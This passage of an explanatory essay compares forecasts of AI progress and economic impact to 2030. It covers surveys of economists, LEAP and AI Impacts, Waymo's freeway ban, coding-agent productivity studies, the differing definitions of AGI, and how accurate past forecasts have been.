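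Timing explains part of this. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the first growth forecast covers the years to 2029, so companies would have had little time to use the new abilities. But the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% even about twenty years after rapid progress. Economists' most common reason was that important technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. For example, factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more once they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, climate change, and limits on power and chips.

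Growth of 3.5% seems low for a world in which AI outperforms people at most work and costs no more. In some economic models, growth keeps accelerating if AI automates both production and research. The AI professionals expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s if progress was rapid. The economists were unsure of their own answers, and when Karger and colleagues pooled their probabilities for that case, the result was a one-in-ten chance of growth above about 8%. Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views of how capable it would become.

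The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey. The economists who took part had less experience and fewer citations than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel Prize winners. Adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the results. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of this year's rapid progress in AI, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance.

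### How widely people expect to use AI in 2030

Murphy and colleagues put the share of American working hours in which people used generative AI at about 4% in November 2024, though estimates ranged from 1.6% to 6.6%. LEAP's median expert forecast 18% for 2030, more than four times as much. The median expert also thought there was a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

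The panellists based their answers on an older estimate of 2%. Anyone who expected use to grow about ninefold would have answered 18%, and might have doubled that figure after seeing the better estimate. The question is also a poor measure of autonomy. If an accountant asks a chatbot for help, her hour counts as assisted, but if an agent does the whole job, there may be no human hour to count, so AI could take over a lot of work without raising this figure much.

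The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Their share was 0.27% in late 2024 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Reaching 20% would require about six doublings, or roughly one a year, and steady growth would put the share at a little over 1% by the end of 2026. Waymo, the largest operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). To grow that fast until 2030, the companies would need many more vehicles and permission to drive them in many more places.

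General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. The forecast does not cover how many people will buy one or how well it will work. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster called humanoid robots experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, and use a lot of energy. Another pointed out that replacing seven million workers would take an enormous number of robots. Manufacturers have to build each one, while developers can copy a software agent as many times as their computers allow.

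### The case that organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Researchers can invent a new AI method quickly, but companies need longer to turn it into useful products, and people need longer still to change their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but did badly in hospitals.

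An important part of their argument is that developers often have to learn from actual use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, illustrates this by comparing Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. AlphaZero could play millions of games without hurting anyone, and the rules determined the winner immediately. Waymo has to learn on real roads, where unusual situations are rare and mistakes can kill.

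Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how much AI could change. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a nonprofit that will study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They don't treat these obstacles as permanent. Even if AI finds promising drugs quickly, for instance, clinical trials will still take years, so they also want researchers to look for ways to speed up trials.

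Many AI company leaders reply that a superintelligent system would overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think this view ignores how organisations and regulation work. A more modest argument, that AI can speed up its own adoption by doing much of the work involved, is harder to dismiss. An agent can read a company's manuals, use the software its employees already use, and write code to connect incompatible systems. By contrast, an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. New companies can also organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from older companies that are slow to change.

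The modest reply is strongest for obstacles made up of difficult or tedious office work, and weaker where people have to wait for evidence, build physical things or agree on rules. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designers are. A better AI system might predict the result, but regulators would want to see that its predictions were right before relying on them.

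Much may also depend on whether AI starts to speed up its own development as much as the AI Futures Project expects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework will hold unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he argues, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Driverless taxis fit the slow-adoption argument well. Google began developing autonomous cars in 2009 with freeways as a goal, but Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. It then had to stop these rides twice within a year.

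Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to fix the problem and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. But the problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it had offered them.

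These incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The regulator was worried about one kind of mistake that the cars kept making around construction workers. A low average crash rate doesn't rule out such a weakness, and because Waymo's cars share their software, a fault in one may affect all of them. The state therefore had good reason to stop the whole fleet, rather than a single driver as the police would with a bad human driver.

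Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people protecting the status quo at the expense of safety. California's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways is a poor example of that, since the cars did fail and the company's earlier repairs didn't work. More capable software would help Waymo get the ban lifted, which supports the reply that better AI removes obstacles. But Waymo would still have to prove that the software works. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the state considers letting the cars return, it wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

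Proof of this kind takes a lot of driving. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show that its cars enter construction zones less than once in ten million miles, Waymo would need them to drive about 30 million miles without entering one. Simulations can replace some of that driving, but they can't cover situations nobody thought to simulate.

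LEAP's 20% forecast could come true despite the ban, because Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. But the ban makes some trips slower or more expensive than with a human driver. If it lasts, driverless companies will have trouble winning long journeys and may have to attract many more short ones to reach 20% of the market.

### More code, but not much more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI has increased the amount of code people write far more than the amount of software they release. Yet programming should be one of the easiest kinds of work for agents to take over, because it is digital, nobody needs a licence to do it, and programmers like new tools.

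The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It included three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code; agents that work alongside a programmer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three, compared with what they would otherwise have produced.

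| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a new tool because they are about to start a lot of work, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

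They explain the pattern by the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. From the figures, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that code *A* and human effort *H* matter equally, and that both start at 1. Output is then

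(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises to 2.8 to match the increase in commits and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but under any weights, better coding agents soon stop raising output much unless people put more effort into the later stages or AI takes those over too.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found the same problem inside companies. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes their study of more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies began using coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more code but didn't complete significantly more features. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from proposing a change to adding it rose from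 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and companies moved more staff into reviewing.

This is good evidence that checking can hold back a very capable technology even without regulators or physical machinery. It is weaker evidence that progress will be slow until 2030. By the end of the study, 95% of the companies had adopted coding agents, which is extremely fast for a new way of working. But they had not yet learned to use them well, and AI had barely begun to help with review, which was causing the delay. Although 80% of the companies had some kind of AI reviewer, AI took part in reviewing only 10.8% of proposed changes. Chen and Stratton think much of the delay could disappear if AI wrote better code that needed less checking.

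There are signs that AI is already helping with the later stages of software development. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the increase with all three generations of tools. But these stages still slow down an AI company with early access to the best models. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, said in June that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do.

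Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps has grown in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Their data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which agents may be improving. They can't yet tell whether the extra apps are mostly poor or whether people haven't found them. Better AI could improve poor apps, but people would still have limited time to try new ones.

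## Why do the forecasts differ by decades?

Even forecasters who agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030 could give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they define AGI differently. The table compares six milestones. One comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", who in *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Each date is the year by which the forecasters see a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, except for the AI Futures Project's, which is the year it considers likely.

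| Milestone and date | Breadth of tasks | Physical work | Human level to match | Cost | What must be true of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI Futures Project: 2027 | AI research | No | The world's best researchers | No fixed limit | One company has it |
| General AI, Metaculus: 2033 | A set of tests | Yes, one robot task | Passes for a person and scores highly in exams | No limit | Its developers have announced it |
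| AGI, Alexander: 2034 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | Good enough to do the job | No limit | It exists |
| HLMI, AI Impacts: 2042 | Every task | Yes | Better than human workers | Less than human workers | It is feasible |
| AGI, LEAP: 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | A professional at the 90th percentile | Up to five times human labour | It is on sale, and most panellists agree that it exists |
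| FAOL, AI Impacts: 2098 | Every occupation | Yes | Better than human workers | Less than human workers | It is feasible |

The last column leaves out some large differences. HLMI only has to be feasible, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The Metaculus question, as quoted in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), asks when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

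Even a single forecast can come with two definitions of AGI. In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation.

### One imagined system of 2030

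Suppose that in 2030 a company sells an AI system that finishes month-long software and research projects alone. It can't do physical work, and it costs three times as much as a person doing the same job.

This system would not be HLMI or bring about FAOL, because it can't do physical work and is too expensive even for the work it can do. It would also fail Metaculus's test for general AI, since it couldn't assemble the model car. It is cheap enough for LEAP's definition of AGI, which ignores physical work. But that definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, and skill at software and research is weak evidence that a system could negotiate a contract or run a sales team.

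The system would probably meet the definition in the Cybernews poll, which requires only that it can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. It might also meet Alexander's, which sets no price limit and would count a system that can't do a tenth of jobs. Whether it counts as a SAR depends on its judgement, because it could finish every research project it started and still choose worse projects than the world's best researchers.

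Two people who expect this system could therefore disagree about whether AGI will exist in 2030. The cost requirement alone needn't separate their dates by much. If the price halved every year, a system that cost three times a human's wage would match that wage in about 19 months. Requiring physical work probably adds more time. Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2028 and general AI, which requires harder exams and a robot, in 2033, so changing the definition added five years within one community.

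### What the definitions can't explain

HLMI, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, would have all the abilities that LEAP's AGI needs, at a low enough price. It would count as LEAP's AGI once a company sold it and the panel recognised it. LEAP's AGI should therefore arrive before HLMI or soon after, but LEAP's experts give a date eight years later than the forecast for HLMI.

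The AI Futures Project's TED-AI, which would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, would very likely have the abilities LEAP requires of AGI. The group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave their AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also requires that the system be sold at a reasonable price and convince a panel. Those requirements might explain a few years of the difference, but are unlikely to explain more than a decade.

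### Who answered, when, and what they gain

| Forecast | Who answered | When they answered | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | Published AI researchers, about 10% of those invited | December 2024 | 24 months |
| Economic effects of AI | Economists and AI professionals, about 3% of those invited | October 2025 to February 2026 | 9–14 months |
| Metaculus's general AI | About 1,800 volunteers | February 2026 | 10 months |
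| LEAP's AGI | A panel that about 7% of those invited had joined by late 2025 | April to May 2026 | 7 months |
| Anthropic staff survey | 1,334 employees | August 2026 | 4 months |
| SAR | The AI Futures Project's own forecasters | November 2026 | Less than a month |

Forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered the same question about slow, moderate and rapid progress that Karger and colleagues had put to their own sample. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the other sample. Both groups were economists, so either they were selected differently in some important way or AI progress in the weeks between the surveys changed people's minds.

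The largest gap between groups, found by Sacher and colleagues, is between Anthropic's staff and the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, Americans in computing, engineering and science expected 33%, and those who used AI regularly expected 40%. Technical work and regular use account for about a quarter of the gap (12 of 47 percentage points). Some of the rest may be because the staff do more programming, which AI is especially good at.

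Employees' knowledge of unreleased models may not explain the remainder, because the two groups nearly agreed about current AI. About a quarter of each thought it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, but nine in ten employees and only 38% of the public expected AI to do this by 2027. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the gap, it would also affect judgements about current systems. This is a reasonable point, although employees have also watched one internal model replace another, so they may know more about the speed of progress even if they agree with the public about its present level.

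Money is another possible explanation, since Anthropic's value depends on what people expect of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But Daniel Kokotajlo no longer works for OpenAI, and his dates are earlier than the company's. His group attracts attention with early dates, though it moved them later when progress seemed slow. Academics also have reputations to protect, and an economist risks more professionally by predicting explosive growth than by predicting 2.5% growth.

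It is easier to correct for the age of survey answers than for bias in them. AI Impacts published its results 21 months after respondents answered. The HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042 between its last two rounds, which were little more than a year apart. If the date kept moving at that pace, it would now be in the mid-2030s, which would remove about half of the gap between 2042 and 2027. This is a rough guess, but opinion can change quickly. NDTV reports that the share of Americans expecting a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August 2026 to 44% in September.

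The survey's age explains less about LEAP's forecasts, because its experts answered well over a year after AI Impacts' respondents and still gave a later date for an easier milestone. However, LEAP's panel answered too early to see some important evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The panel answered near the start of that period.

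### Past technologies or the mechanism at hand

Some forecasters begin with how long similar things have taken before, while others begin with what is driving AI now. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without achieving AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, says that after *m* years without success, the probability of success in the next *n* years is

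*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

Counting in years, this rule gives AGI about a 5% chance by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by 2097. If we count research effort instead, and assume for illustration that it doubles every four years, the next four years will bring as much effort as all of AI's history so far. The same rule then gives about a 50% chance by 2030. Neither version uses any evidence about what AI can do, and their 2030 estimates differ tenfold because they measure past research differently.

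Economic estimates differ for a similar reason. Karger and colleagues sort the research into three schools according to how much human labour each expects AI to replace. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks now exposed to AI are low-value or hard to automate reliably. A middle group expects between 0.25 and 1.3 points. In the third school's models, growth can keep accelerating.

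Alexander uses both approaches. He starts with METR's trend, then moves his dates later, partly because intelligent people who compare AI with earlier technologies expect slow change. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Because personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, he thinks AI may need around ten years after AGI to do half of all knowledge work. A journalist could therefore report his forecast as 2034 for AGI or about 2044 for half of knowledge work. He also expects AI to surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields about four years after AGI, before employers have finished adopting human-level AI.

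### Will AI-run research compound?

Forecasters disagree most about what happens once AI can do research alone. The 25 researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* broadly agreed that AI agents would develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, and their predictions diverged only after that. Forecasters also disagree about whether self-improvement has begun. Playtech reports that 26% of respondents in the Cybernews poll said AI could already improve itself recursively, 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

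Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, so that six years of progress like that from 2018 to 2024 would take two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Even when forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects, the estimate was 18%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers it quite possible that within a year of replacing the best AI researchers, AI will outperform experts at nearly everything.

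Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since progress could stop for lack of computing power or become extremely fast. His median of 2034 is therefore a compromise between these very different futures.

### Separating doubt from disagreement

To split the variation in LEAP forecasts into uncertainty (49%) and disagreement (51%), Murphy and colleagues used variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose Gita expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and Hugo expects 20%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of each person's forecast is 5², or 25. Their two forecasts also lie 5 points on either side of the average, 15%, which adds another 25. In general,

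total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of their central forecasts

so half of the total of 50 is uncertainty and half is disagreement, much as in LEAP. If Gita and Hugo settled their argument, the standard deviation would fall from 7.1 points to 5. The range of likely outcomes would be only about 30% narrower.

Karger and colleagues divide the variation again to test economist Tom Cunningham's claim that people disagree about AI itself rather than about economics. They separate the rapid scenario from the other two and ask how much of the variation in forecasts comes from not knowing which will happen. In their invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects economic growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table compares this example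 with the real answers of economists and AI professionals.

| Source of variation | Invented example | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 8% | 79% | 69% | 45% |
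| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 3% | 16% | 26% | 52% |

The real experts' disagreement was mostly about the economy, but this doesn't mean that they agreed about AI. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. These differences hardly affect the result because economists expect rapid progress to change growth so little. If its probability is *p* and it adds *d* percentage points to growth, not knowing whether it will happen contributes a variance of

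*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

A 14% chance that rapid AI progress adds 0.9 points to growth contributes about 0.1 to the total variance of about 2.2 for growth in 2030, or roughly 4%, close to the 5% in the table. For someone who expected rapid progress to add 10 points, the contribution would be about 12, and uncertainty about AI would account for most of the total variance.

The scenarios also stop at 2030. If two economists agree about AI in 2030 but one expects it to improve much faster in the 2040s, the method counts their disagreement over growth in 2050 as a disagreement about the economy. It counts uncertainty about recessions and wars the same way. The study therefore shows that these experts' growth forecasts don't depend much on their view of AI in 2030, but not that they disagree mostly about AI's effects.

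Sacher and colleagues' findings are closer to Cunningham's view. Among both Anthropic's staff and American workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups differed much more about what AI would be able to do. Both studies may be right about the people they surveyed, because economists hold a fairly narrow range of views about AI and disagree about its effects, while AI company staff and the public have very different expectations of its future abilities.

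### What should an outsider do?

In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, says non-experts can usually trust a consensus, but there isn't one in these answers. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, so it may not be necessary to decide between them.

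An official deciding whether to train staff to supervise agents needs to know when something like the imagined system will be on sale, and can ignore forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL). She should prefer recent forecasts and ask what each group assumes about compounding. She can't easily choose by track record, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early and those who expected it late had predicted 2025 progress about equally well.

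For a reader who can't tell which forecast is right, averaging them is safer than picking one. For example, if three groups put the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2030 at 80%, 30% and 5%, the equally weighted average is 38%. If the reader distrusts the 80% forecast and gives it only a tenth of the weight, splitting the rest equally, the average is 24%. A precaution that is worthwhile above 20% is justified under either weighting, so the reader can decide to take it without resolving the disagreement.

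She can also change the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose the same groups put the chance of such AI by the end of 2028 at 70%, 10% and 1%. If she began with equal weights, she should cut the first group's from 33% to 14% if the AI hasn't arrived by then, or raise it to 86% if it has. Since two years could change her view this much, she has good reason to choose precautions that she can expand or cancel later.

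## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, especially at mathematics, but some leading figures in AI have predicted things that didn't happen on time. Forecasts that jobs and economic growth would hardly change have been much more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for the end of 2030 yet, so this evidence comes from forecasts with earlier deadlines and from a few long-range ones whose milestones AI reached early.

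### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Suppose Ines gives an 80% chance to each of four events, and three of them happen. Her penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 for each event that happened and 0.8² = 0.64 for the one that didn't, so her average is

(3 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.19

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened. If Ines had said 99% instead of 80%, she would have scored 0.245, so a single overconfident mistake would have erased almost all of her advantage over that person.

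Counting hits and misses is less informative than Brier scores. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. A hit rate of 48% could mean poor judgement or bold predictions, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time. Brier scores are also hard to compare if people answered different questions. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that each adjustment adds uncertainty.

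Most of the 2030 forecasts that we can judge today underestimated progress, because nobody can prove a forecast too bold until its deadline passes. If an expert predicted that AI would score 75% on a test by the end of 2030, a score of 88% in 2026 already proves her too cautious, but a prediction of 100% could still come true. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test, although someone who is good at predicting the next year may be bad at predicting the next five.

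### A tournament that began before ChatGPT

The largest such test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

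Four of the results concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. Three of the tests were MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. The fourth result was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the Brier score this implies if we treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

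| Result | Experts' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Both groups did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, and the superforecasters did much worse than the experts. But the rapid improvement of language models caused all four results, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

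Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields, which improves accuracy only when progress is fast.

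Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

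Researchers' forecasts of AI progress haven't always been too cautious. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall, although AI still hadn't mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds.

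### LEAP's forecasts so far

In October 2026, Todd compared LEAP's forecasts with what had happened. He is a member of the panel, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether others' forecasts were too slow. But most of his comparisons agree with other sources.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 88–94% in 2026 |
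| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

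The FrontierMath result calls for some caution, partly because the test has changed. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If a problem's answer key was wrong, a model that solved it correctly was marked wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the rise. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Still, AI has proved famous conjectures, so it is hard to argue that the test greatly exaggerates its mathematical ability.

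Todd puts the LiveCodeBench Pro record at 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33% for GPT-5.2. These percentages are based on only 15 problems, so the gap is three problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so a reader of the institute's post argued that GPT-5.2's five solutions were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

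The panel's forecast for working hours was too low, even though it assumed too much growth. Panellists started from the outdated estimate of 2%, so their forecast of 4% meant that use would double. Use grew by only around 40% from the better starting estimate of about 4%. To reach the 18% that the median expert forecast for 2030, it would now have to grow by 26% a year.

Almost everyone underestimated revenue, although Todd may have overestimated it. His median forecast for leading AI companies' annual revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. He says most of his forecasts that proved too slow came from uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

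The LEAP panel mostly underestimated AI's test scores, but people who followed AI closely did better on some of the same tests. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where they expected 88% and the result was 81%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. A much smaller group, the 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), forecast 66%, which was far too high.

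### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

Forecasters were most clearly wrong about the hardest problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem. Todd reports that those surveyed in December 2024 gave a slightly later date, about 2054, but moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine better than people at every task, five years earlier, to 2042. It is strange that they expected HLMI 12 years before a machine that could solve such a problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because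 a machine could outperform people at every task without solving problems that people hadn't solved either.

The median forecast from LEAP's experts in August and September 2025 was more optimistic. The experts' median was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

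In September 2026, AI solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem was whether a smooth flow in unlimited three-dimensional space can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine explains that earlier results had moved towards an answer by studying simpler cases, such as a fluid inside a cylinder. Scientific American reports that the problem as the Clay institute wrote it is solved, but that people dispute who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on it with Levent Alpöge using OpenAI's Codex, says he doesn't know how an OpenAI team reconstructed the details of the pair's approach so quickly.

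In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude solved another of the seven problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

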